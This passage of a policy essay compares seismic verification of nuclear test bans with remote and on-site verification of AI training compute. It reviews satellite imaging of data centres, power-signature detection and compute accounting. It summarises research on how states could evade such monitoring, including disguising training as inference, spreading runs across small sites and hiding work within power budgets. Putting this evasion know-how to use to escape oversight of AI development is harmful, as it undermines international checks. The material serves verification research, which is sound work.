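How much this matters depends on what a state could learn from such small explosions. According to the National Research Council, as summarised by Liang, hydronuclear tests are useful mainly for checking safety and some details of computer models. Explosions of up to 100 tons could also help a state develop simple low-yield fission weapons. With explosions between 100 tons and 1 kt, it could check some new designs for the implosion that sets off a weapon, and prove that a compact weapon works.

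A test of 200 to 400 tons would therefore have had real military value, particularly for China, which has carried out only 45 announced tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States. SWP considers a test of a new low-yield warhead the most likely purpose, because such a yield would be unusually high for a safety test. But an American safety test in 1957, Coulomb-C, unexpectedly yielded 500 tons. The 2002 study concluded that hidden low-yield tests would add little to the threat that Russia and China already posed to the United States, but China's arsenal is much larger now.

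### Visits to test sites

If the CTBT had been in force, the United States could have asked China for an explanation or requested an inspection. Osugi thinks this might have cleared up the suspicion. But inspectors might have struggled to find the right place. The smallest circle that includes both of the CTBTO's locations covers about 2,700 square kilometres, well over the 1,000 that inspectors may search, and the test site lies outside the circle. Osugi also mentions the treaty's provision for states to give notice of large chemical explosions, but it applies only to explosions of 300 tons or more, so it would not have covered a 10-ton blast.

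Rodgers and Bermudez propose that the United States, Russia and China open their test sites to one another without waiting for the treaty. Visitors could place radiation detectors near an experiment to check whether it starts a chain reaction, which no distant seismograph can do. Hosts would worry about exposing weapon designs, so visitors would probably have to use simple instruments that reveal little else. Setting off a chemical explosion of known size at Lop Nor, with visitors present, would also calibrate the seismic path to Makanchi and narrow the range of possible yields for the 2020 event.

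Visitors could still look for evidence of the 2020 event. Any xenon-133 it produced decayed long ago, but caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years, so drilling into the right cavity would probably settle the question. China would have to show them where to drill, or at least let them search its tunnels. So far it has declined even to send its own observers to Nevada.

Rodgers and Bermudez also suggest a fallback in case Washington insists on testing. The powers could permit very small tests, perhaps below 500 tons, under agreed monitoring. That limit would be close to the smallest test the treaty network can identify, but it would legalise tests of the size that the United States accuses China of hiding. Monitors would still have to measure yields near the limit and watch for decoupling, so countries would argue about whether a test exceeded 500 tons instead of whether one took place.

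## Why did seismic verification outlast hostility?

Seismic measurement has continued through every crisis since 1958, but some disputes about what the measurements meant have lasted much longer than others. American officials dropped their suspicion about the Kara Sea earthquake in under three months, while the dispute over Soviet yields lasted about fourteen years and the one over India's 1998 tests is still open. A station in Kazakhstan recorded the 2020 event near Lop Nor without China's help, but Washington and Beijing still disagree about what it was.

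Scholars have explained this record by the physics of the signal, the institutions of earthquake science and the politics of test bans. Physics best explains why measurement survived, but settling disputes depended much more on politics and on who held the data.

### Learning enough without learning too much

Governments cannot stop seismic waves from crossing their borders, and the waves carry little information about anything except the event that caused them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why it matters that monitoring reveals so little else. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to arm, and a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

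In their model, one state may arm secretly and another monitors it. In each period the first state can pay a cost k to try for a new weapon, and it succeeds with probability λ. Success becomes known at once. If the attempt fails, the monitor detects it with probability τ. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the first state will keep to a deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is the deal's value in avoiding an arms race, which a cheater loses if caught, and G is the gain from cheating successfully. With λ = 0.1, k = 1, S = 10 and G = 40, the deal holds if the monitor detects at least 22 per cent of failed attempts. If G doubles to 80, the monitor must detect 67 per cent. Monitoring can therefore be imperfect, but it has to improve as the gain from cheating grows.

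Letting inspectors in makes cheating easier to detect, but it also gives the monitoring state military information. If that state learns enough, it gains more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. An agreement needs enough openness to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman test this on several arms races. Between the world wars, battleships took years to build in open docks, so spies could count them and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, because factories could switch from civil to military aircraft. Britain resisted inspection partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material were. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that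 had concealed the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that avoid the problem. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, but ended up proposing access to one factory and a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes similar confidentiality a requirement for checks on AI data centres.

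Seismographs outside a country can monitor it without its cooperation, much as spies counted battleships. The control posts proposed for Soviet soil would have been more intrusive. Richards and Zavales describe a 1960 Pentagon-sponsored study in which installing 21 posts involved building large American airfields in the Soviet Union and hiring icebreakers to bring supplies. The study's cost estimate of $1 to 5 billion proved inflated, and officials declared the study invalid within weeks. A seismometer in a sealed box would have exposed far less of the country to outsiders.

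A seismograph can reveal a military secret, though, because it can show the yield of a lawful weapons test. A state that obeys a yield limit still gives its rival information about its weapons with every explosion, whereas a state that obeys a complete ban has no tests to reveal. This may be why Soviet officials let American instruments run near Semipalatinsk during the 1986 moratorium but sealed them before each test in 1987.

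The seismic signal from a nuclear explosion will always leave the country, but other countries may not notice it. On 16 September 1979 the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion of less than a kiloton in Ukraine. According to Richards, the West did not know about it until the Russian press mentioned it.

### Earthquakes, money and experts

Earthquake science gave many countries a reason to host seismographs, including some that were unlikely to have welcomed an American monitoring post. It was a much less reliable source of money for them, as the neglect of the WWSSN in the 1970s showed. Most of the money for monitoring research came from defence budgets, and people who distrusted test bans had their own reasons to support the research. In 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff made their approval of the partial ban conditional on better monitoring of Soviet compliance, as well as a large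 programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories and readiness to resume testing in the atmosphere.

That support lasted. According to an abstract from the Seismological Society of America, defence agencies, led by DARPA, provided the technical basis for every American test-ban negotiation from the start of Vela. In 1994 the Pentagon passed responsibility for the research to the Energy Department, which kept funding universities through open competitions. Governments wanted to know about their rivals' tests whether or not they wanted a treaty, and this probably did more than earthquake research to keep the instruments running.

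Seismologists' larger contribution was to check officials' claims, but they could not always do so. Barth found that in the late 1950s Soviet and American scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and the handling of data. At Geneva in 1959, a technical working group failed to agree on a joint statement and attached separate Soviet, British and American annexes to its report.

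By the 1980s American seismologists had thousands of records that no agency controlled, and they were contradicting their own government in public. In 1992 Richards used seismic records to examine a May 1983 event in Xinjiang that some newspapers had described as a Chinese nuclear test on Pakistan's behalf. He concluded that it was an earthquake, partly because it had produced surface waves.

Experts also needed people to listen to their findings. In Columbia University's *Ear to the Ground, Listening for Nuclear Blasts*, Lynn Sykes recalled that his papers on Soviet tests gained attention only gradually, as Congress held hearings in the 1980s. He took part in at least five of them. He remembered strong resistance from conservatives, particularly at DARPA, the agency that had paid for much of the science.

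The political scientist Matthew Evangelista went further in *Unarmed Forces* (1999), arguing that contacts between Soviet and Western scientists helped change Soviet arms policy. The stations of 1986 partly support his argument. Soviet leaders adopted a plan that the scientists had supplied, and the CPSU Central Committee instructed the foreign ministry to tell Washington that the Soviet government supported an agreement "reached between the Soviet and American scientists".

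Similar contacts had achieved less a generation earlier. In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed the "black boxes" at a Pugwash conference, one of a series of meetings between scientists from both blocs, but the two governments never agreed on how many to install. Gorbachev probably made the difference in 1986. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make arms control between enemies possible. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* looks beyond the American-Russian cases and finds that arms control is possible in tense times as well as calm ones.

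### Verification as an argument

Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that states agree on verification when the main players want a treaty and think that workable checks will have tolerable drawbacks. Players who don't want the treaty use objections about verification to block it. She also considers the technical problems real, because checks designed by adversaries create opportunities for spying and cheating, and the treaty's opponents make these problems worse.

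The best evidence for her view is that the standard of proof rose as the measurements improved. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted that yield estimates for Soviet tests might be wrong by a factor of 2. They reasoned that repeated violations would show up, and that a single oversized test would bring little military advantage. In the 1980s the Reagan administration called a factor of 2 inadequate, even though that figure now covered 95 per cent of cases, up from 90. By the 95 per cent convention, van der Vink and Paine write, officials in 1974 had accepted a factor of about 2.5.

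The Pentagon argued for stricter verification because new Soviet warheads were smaller, mostly around 500 kt, which made an illegal test of 300 to 450 kt more useful than before. Van der Vink and Paine reply that more accurate missiles and better ways of extrapolating from small tests had made large tests less important. Both arguments are reasonable, but they are about the military value of tests, not seismology. American officials have traditionally judged verification by whether they could detect militarily significant cheating in time to respond, a standard that New Paradigms Forum's *Challenges of Knowing and Not Knowing* calls the Baker-Nitze test.

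Refusals of data are harder to explain on technical grounds. In 1979 American negotiators proposed an American seismic station at Obninsk, in Russia. Moscow accepted a few months later, but by then Washington had decided that export controls imposed over Afghanistan ruled out supplying the equipment. In 1987 members of Congress proposed 12 American stations in the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials seemed willing. The White House rejected the plan while criticising seismologists for having no data from Soviet soil. It also withheld the yields of five past Soviet tests and of the 1988 joint experiment at Semipalatinsk. According to Thomas Cochran's sworn account, a Soviet deputy foreign minister had said that the Soviet side suggested publishing them.

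White House officials privately told *Scientific American* in 1988 that they hoped to draw attention away from supporters of a complete ban by seeming to make progress towards one. Supporters made tactical choices too. President Carter withdrew the 150 kt treaty from the Senate, and supporters feared that a vote on it would let opponents attach conditions that ruled out a complete ban.

Coe and Vaynman accept that domestic politics obstructs arms control, but they attribute this to their trade-off. They argue that hawks in each country object because the other country will not allow sufficiently thorough checks. That explanation fits the inspection talks of 1958 to 1963 well, but not 1979 or 1987, when the Soviet Union was willing to admit the instruments. Export controls are a weak excuse for the later refusal, since the NRDC had obtained a licence for similar equipment in little more than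 a week.

The model also assumes that both sides gain if neither arms. Many American officials wanted to test whether or not a rival did. In 1992 President Bush told Congress that future tests would serve only to keep American weapons safe and reliable. A government that believes it needs such tests loses something under a ban even if its rival complies.

Much of the evidence for the political explanation comes from participants in the dispute. Van der Vink, Paine and Richards all defended seismic monitoring against official criticism. As recently as February 2026, Richards was scheduled to speak about policy makers who are "hostile to a conclusion strongly held by the technical community", according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security (2026). But the refusals of 1979 and 1987 are evidence that does not depend on anyone's opinion of seismology, and so is the Reagan administration's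 announcement, recorded by Gallagher, that a complete ban was not a priority even if it could be verified.

Political will determined whether there would be a treaty, but the available instruments did much to determine which tests it covered. The partial ban of 1963 covered only the tests that each side could already detect.

### Which features mattered for what?

For each feature of seismic monitoring, the table compares cases that had it with cases where it was missing or weak. The last column gives the kind of survival the feature mainly helped.

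| Feature | Present | Absent or weak | Mainly helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal independent of consent | Pakistan, 1998: 65 stations recorded the first test after Nilore went silent | Radioactive debris from Nyonoksa, 2019: four Russian stations stopped sending data, and the network lost those measurements | Measurement |
| Redundancy | Kara Sea, 1997: other stations located the event while the nearest array was down | Lop Nor, 2020: one station recorded the event, and its location is still uncertain | Both |
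| Low intrusiveness | Experts' data exchange, 1984: it went ahead during a very hostile period | On-site inspections, 1958–63: no agreed number, so underground tests stayed legal | Measurement inside the observed country |
| Civil use | WWSSN, 1960s: institutions in many countries hosted stations | AFTAC's secret network: it kept running on military money | Access to hosts |
| Open data | India, 1998: outsiders could challenge the official yield | Soviet TNT explosion, 1960: an American adviser rejected a correct report for lack of details | Settlement |
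| Independent experts | Soviet yields, 1980s: university seismologists exposed the error in the official estimates | Geneva, 1959: experts split along national lines | Settlement |
| Limits matched to capability | Partial ban, 1963: each side could check the banned tests itself | Complete ban: no network can detect explosions down to zero yield | Settlement |

These comparisons are rough because the features tend to occur together. The Kara Sea case had redundancy, shared data and independent experts, so nobody can say how quickly the suspicion would have faded if one of them had been missing. Geneva in 1959 lacked both good data and independent experts. Open data and experts were not enough to settle the yields of India's tests, because nobody outside India had calibrated the test site.

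AFTAC's survival suggests that civil use is helpful but not essential. The civil uses of a monitoring instrument are also separate from those of the restricted technology. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to limit a rival's military technology without giving up its civilian uses. Test bans largely avoided this dilemma because few industries stood to lose from them. The United States carried out its last nuclear explosion for civil engineering in 1973, and environmental concerns had effectively ended the larger Soviet programme by late 1988.

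A limit can also be easy to monitor in one respect and hard in another. Any network could detect a 150 kt explosion, but better detection could not have ended the dispute over how large Soviet tests were. That dispute faded after the joint experiment of 1988, which both governments had to agree to.

Even agreement that a violation occurred does not determine the response. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, argues that detecting a violation is not enough without clear and assured consequences. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American group sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The Soviet case fits this complaint only partly, since the Reagan administration accused Moscow openly and repeatedly but went on observing the 150 kt limit itself.

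## Can AI training be detected from outside a country?

Seismologists in Norway could record Soviet tests because an explosion's seismic waves cross borders. A training run, the computation that produces an AI model, sends out no such signal. But a large run takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat that the operator must remove. A foreign government can look for the chips, the power supply and the heat without asking permission.

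All of these are features of the data centre that houses the chips, and they look much the same whether or not a training run is under way. Relying on them is like being able to locate nuclear test sites without being able to detect the tests.

### Finding the buildings

The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of the world's largest AI data centres, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish such a site from a warehouse or factory on a satellite image: cooling units on or around the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling units are conspicuous because AI chips are packed tightly. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips, a little over 2 metres tall, draws more than 100 kW, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centres.

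Analysts usually need a lead to know where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that satellite images are good for following construction at a known site but poor for finding new sites, because many large buildings look alike. Epoch AI finds most of its sites through news reports, company announcements and earlier research. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database misses many sites below 100 MW, and Epoch's model cannot handle buildings with no obvious cooling equipment outside, such as Amazon's standard design. Most owners of the missing sites are probably not hiding them. An intelligence agency has better images and more sources, so it would presumably find more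 sites, but it would be searching for ones whose owners were trying to hide them.

Building a data centre gives observers far more warning than a nuclear test does. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, in October 2023, 20 months before the first building went into operation. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) cites a local report of nearly 30,000 construction workers on 22 data-centre projects in one industrial zone. Plans also leak, as when TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) gave the number and model of the chips while the Chinese AI company was still building the site.

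Images can also contradict official statements, as seismograms did in the 1980s. In April 2025 the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its Ajman data centre were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35.

If analysts know roughly how many chips a country has made and bought, they can compare that number with the number of chips at the sites they have found. They can also estimate how many chips the country could make. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Analysts can use such totals to set an upper limit on how much computing a country could be hiding, but not to locate the chips.

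### The estimate for Horinger

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch AI estimated the capacity of the Huawei campus that November. Epoch AI first excluded the northern zone, because its buildings had too few cooling towers for dense racks of AI chips. It then used the type, size and number of cooling units to calculate that the four remaining buildings could supply 286 MW to computing equipment.

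In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. In one image, water vapour seemed to hang over a cooling tower. In another, some of the fans had coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan is turning. Three of the four buildings seemed to be in operation, and Epoch AI expected the last to follow by December. It also assumed that about 76 per cent of the rack space was full, which is the reported figure for the district. That lowers the 286 MW to about 217 MW, of which the three buildings that seemed to be running account for 170 MW.

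No image showed a chip, so Cottier and Bye inferred the number of each type from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming four months between sale and installation. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, these are equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common unit of comparison, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

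The top of the 90 per cent confidence interval is about four times the bottom, so the estimate has an uncertainty factor of 2. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted the same factor, at the same confidence level, for the yields of Soviet tests. That precision is impressive for a private group's first look at a closed site using commercial images.

But the interval depends on the cooling formula being right for Chinese equipment, and Epoch AI has had few chances to calibrate it. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned a site's true cooling capacity, one of which was a Google building in Nebraska. In other comparisons, its estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of the reference value, but some agreement was expected because Epoch AI had adjusted the model to fit the reference data. Its own analysis suggests that its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the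 truth 80 per cent of the time. Unfamiliar equipment can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated an impossible 1.5 GW for one building.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. The Horinger estimate partly addresses their argument about power use. They still have a point about chips, because the chip numbers came from sales data.

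### Training or something else?

The 81,000 H100-equivalents measure computing capacity, which Huawei could be using to train models or to run finished models for users (inference). Its documents describe the servers at Horinger as suitable for both. A chip turns electricity into heat whatever it is calculating, including work unrelated to AI. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes a thermal satellite image of a hot industrial site in Texas that was a cryptocurrency mine. SatVu's newer satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. It should be better at showing which buildings are hot, but not at showing what the chips inside are calculating.

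Chip trade totals do not show what the chips are used for. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that to learn how China uses its computing power, Washington would need something like a rule requiring companies to identify their customers.

The second-by-second pattern of power use offers a clue to whether chips are being used for training or inference. In most large training runs, thousands of chips calculate at the same time, then pause to exchange results before the next step. Power falls by around 30 per cent during the pause, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

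In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) placed a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy on models it had not seen before.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studied a whole site using simulated data. Its method follows the once-a-second beat even when it speeds up or slows down. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. At that rate, testing every five minutes would produce about three false alarms a day at a site with no training runs. Combining the results over a day cut false alarms to about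 0.1 per cent per site.

| Measurement | Undisguised work | Training disguised as inference |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip (Gargiulo and Kulp) | 97% of traces classified correctly | At least 99% detected for three kinds of disguise; 48–88% for a fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| The chip's own sensors, read once a second (an earlier study cited by Gargiulo and Kulp) | Reliable detection | 98.2% average accuracy; 42.6% in the hardest case |
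| Simulated meter for a whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | At least 96% detected in five minutes | At least 87% detected within a day |

These are good results, and the most successful disguise in the simulation needed 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result, at least for a small model. But nobody has yet tested the site-wide method on a real data centre, and Kimpson and colleagues had to devise their own model of how power varies during inference. The method also detects a regular beat rather than training itself, and large batches of inference or the chips' own power controls can produce a similar beat.

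The larger difficulty for a foreign government is distance. The site-wide method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A satellite taking thermal images as it passes overhead cannot provide those readings. Large training runs cause power swings that grid operators already treat as an engineering problem, so someone with access to a country's grid data might conceivably detect them, but neither study tested this.

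### From megawatts to operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a model. An outside observer who knew that a site was training could estimate it as

training compute = (P / p) × R × u × t

where P is the power supplied to the computing equipment, p is the power per chip including its share of the server and network, R is the chip's top speed, u is the fraction of that speed the run achieves and t is the time. A 100 MW site at 1.4 kW per chip holds about 71,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the run achieves 40 per cent of that for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the total is about 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

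The 100 MW must be the power that reaches the computers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a whole site typically uses about 1.3 times as much. If the 100 MW included cooling and other overheads, it would power only 55,000 chips, and the total would fall to 1.7 × 10²⁶.

The type of chip matters more. The table uses the same 100 MW, 40 per cent and 90 days, and takes each chip's speed at 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use. The figures for Google's site come from Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*.

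| Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 36,000 | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Huawei's at Horinger, 2026 | 48,000 | 2.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Google's at Omaha, 2026 | 84,000 | 5.2 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia Blackwell, assuming 2 kW per chip | 125,000 | 7.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Google's at Omaha, projected for 2028 | 229,000 | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |

The same power can therefore support computing totals that differ by a factor of six. An observer who knows the owner and the date can narrow this down, but still has to guess how efficiently the run used the chips, how long it lasted and how much of the site it occupied. If the errors are independent, their uncertainty factors combine as

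F = exp √(ln²F₁ + ln²F₂ + …)

In the next table, the factor for power is Epoch AI's 80 per cent figure. The rest are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Quantity | Uncertainty factor | Combined factor so far | If every error has the same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, from images | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Computing per megawatt | 2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| Fraction of top speed achieved | 1.5 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
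| Length of the run | 2 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Share of the site used | 2 | 3.7 | 17 |

With a combined uncertainty factor of 3.7, an estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁶ means the true figure could be anywhere from 6 × 10²⁵ to 8 × 10²⁶. This range assumes the site was training a model, and if it spent the 90 days serving users instead, the amount of training compute was zero.

Outside measurement is more useful for setting an upper limit. The example site could not have exceeded 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, even with every chip at full speed. Norwegian seismologists set the same kind of limit on India's tests of 13 May 1998, which produced no detected seismic signal.

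How much an upper limit helps depends on the threshold the rule sets. A former US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an example threshold in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A 90-day run of that size would need about 45 MW with the chips in the first example, or 13 MW with Blackwell chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run above 10²⁴ operations. The 100 MW site would pass that limit in under ten hours, and about 320 of its chips, drawing 450 kW, could reach it in 90 days. Nobody could pick out a 450 kW load from orbit, so this rule, like the CTBT's ban on explosions of any size, would prohibit some activity too small to detect remotely.

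Even a perfect power meter on the site would leave a good deal of doubt about the amount of computing. Kimpson and colleagues write the power as

P = rF + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes and P₀ covers everything else, such as cooling. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, none of which the meter can see. They then asked how much undeclared work an operator could do without making the total energy look suspicious. Tests on Nvidia A100 chips gave a worst-case limit of 116 per cent of what the machine could do in the declared number format over the same period. (The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster format.) This limit combines several extremes that may not be possible together, but one schedule they examined did hide at least 41 per cent. With the strictest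 additional checks, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent.

In effect, r plays the same role as local geology in a yield formula. Geology stays the same between tests, but a data-centre operator can change r from hour to hour, so a calibration may hold only for the work that was running when it was made.

### Hiding a training run

A state could also spread a training run over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres work on the same run, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips each. At 1.4 kW per chip, such a site would use 7 MW, and fourteen of them would hold about as many chips as the 100 MW site. Companies would probably keep using a few large sites if governments left training unrestricted, but Scher and Thiergart expect a state that was breaking a ban to use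 many small ones.

Setting off a nuclear test in a cavity, known as decoupling, is similar to spreading AI training across many sites, because both try to keep the signal below what the other side can detect. But a cavity weakens the seismic waves, while spreading still takes at least as many chips and megawatts in total. Those chips still appear in estimates of national production and imports. The sites also have to exchange a lot of data, which slows the work. This is why Scher and Thiergart would track chips first and look for secret data centres second. The supply chain for AI chips is narrow, and a chip counted at the factory is easier to follow than one already hidden in an ordinary building.

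Progress in AI shrinks the signal without anyone trying to hide. By Epoch AI's projection, each megawatt at Google's Omaha site will support 2.7 times as much computing in 2028 as in 2026. Better algorithms and data also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose, for illustration, that this requirement halves every year. After two years, a model that once took a 100 MW site would take one of about 9 MW:

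100 / (2.7 × 2²) ≈ 9 MW

At that pace, the footprint would shrink 70-fold in about three and a half years. A full decoupling cavity shrinks the seismic waves of a 1 kt explosion by the same factor, but there is a limit to how much a cavity can muffle, and no comparable limit on training efficiency is known. A treaty that capped the number of operations used in training would have to lower the cap repeatedly to keep preventing the same abilities. The most advanced models are a partial exception, because companies have so far used efficiency gains to train better models at even larger sites.

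### Are large clusters hard to hide?

Scher and colleagues, who want governments to halt the development of superintelligence, consider limits on training practical to verify because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a leading model needs thousands of them. Epoch AI expects data centres without visible cooling to become less practical as chips draw more power. Scher and colleagues would still combine outside observation with compulsory reporting, whistleblowers and inspections. Baker and colleagues treat finding hidden data centres as a separate task from checking known ones, and regard satellite images only as a supplement to other methods.

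In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Fujimoto and Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, are more doubtful about the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that there is no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome from AI before it happens. Research on the inner workings of AI models has not yet produced evidence that experts everywhere would accept.

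Both assessments can be right because they concern different things. A data centre's power and the number of chips in it are physical quantities, and experts from rival countries could argue about them much as they argued about yields. Neither quantity shows how dangerous a model is. Seismologists never had to judge how dangerous a warhead was, because the treaties banned or limited the explosion itself. A limit on training compute would also give AI monitors a quantity to measure, but it would be useful only while the amount of compute remained a fair guide to what a model can do.

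## Which cooperative arrangements could AI monitoring copy?

Outside observers can estimate how much computing a data centre could do. But to learn what its chips are doing, they need instruments or people inside, and the host government has to let them in. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four jobs. A monitor has to confirm that a state's declared work matches its description, that the models involved have the required properties, that the chips at known sites did nothing else, and that there are no hidden sites. Satellites help mainly with the search for hidden sites.

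### Sensors that the host runs

A host state owns its treaty seismic stations, signs their data and sends the data to Vienna. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of AI verification, each a largely independent way of checking compliance. The first three would put comparable sensors in data centres.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Each chip logs traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | The monitor has to trust the chip's supplier, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
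| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips and compare them with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
| Physical sensors, such as power meters | Analysts estimate a site's total computing and check that the declared jobs add up to it | It probably needs separate trusted computers to repeat some of the jobs |
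| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | It depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers reveal a violation | Accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other states cannot easily check the evidence |

The third layer relies on what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. The data centre keeps a register of every job, the monitor verifies as many entries as possible, and the remainder sets a limit on what the owner could be hiding:

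hidden computing ≤ (chip-hours available − chip-hours verified) × operations per chip-hour

A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. Each chip can do 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and does 40 per cent of that in practice. If the monitor verifies 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the other 360,000 could supply about 10²⁴ operations, enough for a training run at the limit that Scher and colleagues propose. At that rate, it would take about eight years to reach the old American reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

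To verify entries, the monitor could repeat a random sample of the jobs. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance of catching at least one in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the log entries are false, repeating the jobs behind 300 randomly chosen entries gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false entry. But the same job can produce slightly different results when it runs twice, and a cheat could design code or data to pass the test. The repeats would also have to run in a data centre that both governments trusted not to leak, and building one is an unsolved problem.

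Scher and Thiergart also suggest a cruder method that needs no access to code. Inspectors would limit chips to groups of, say, 128, with fast links within each group but only a slow link to the outside. Answering users in text needs little bandwidth, perhaps 1 megabyte a second for the group. Training a model with 100 billion parameters at 2 bytes each across groups requires exchanging about 200 gigabytes at every step, which would take more than two days over that link. Compressing the data a hundredfold would cut this to about half an hour, so progress in distributed training weakens the method. A single group of 128 H100s could also still reach 10²⁴ operations in under four months.

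False data from a data centre's power meter would be harder to detect than false data from a seismic station. Large earthquakes register at many stations, which helps expose a station with false readings. No natural event registers on every data centre's power meter, so a monitor would depend much more on inspecting the meter itself.

These tools were not ready in 2026. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they studied needed years of research. A year later, Baker and colleagues expected a determined state to get around the three technical layers until that research made substantial progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device to capture a cluster's traffic so that both sides could check it later, but the design is still schematic. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is no expert,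 concludes in his overview *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

### Gathering the chips

The 1974 treaty made yields easier to monitor by confining weapons tests to declared sites. The draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would similarly gather chips in monitored facilities. Police and intelligence agencies would find existing chips, governments would move them to these facilities, and officials would track new chips from the factory. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and larger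 ones would be illegal.

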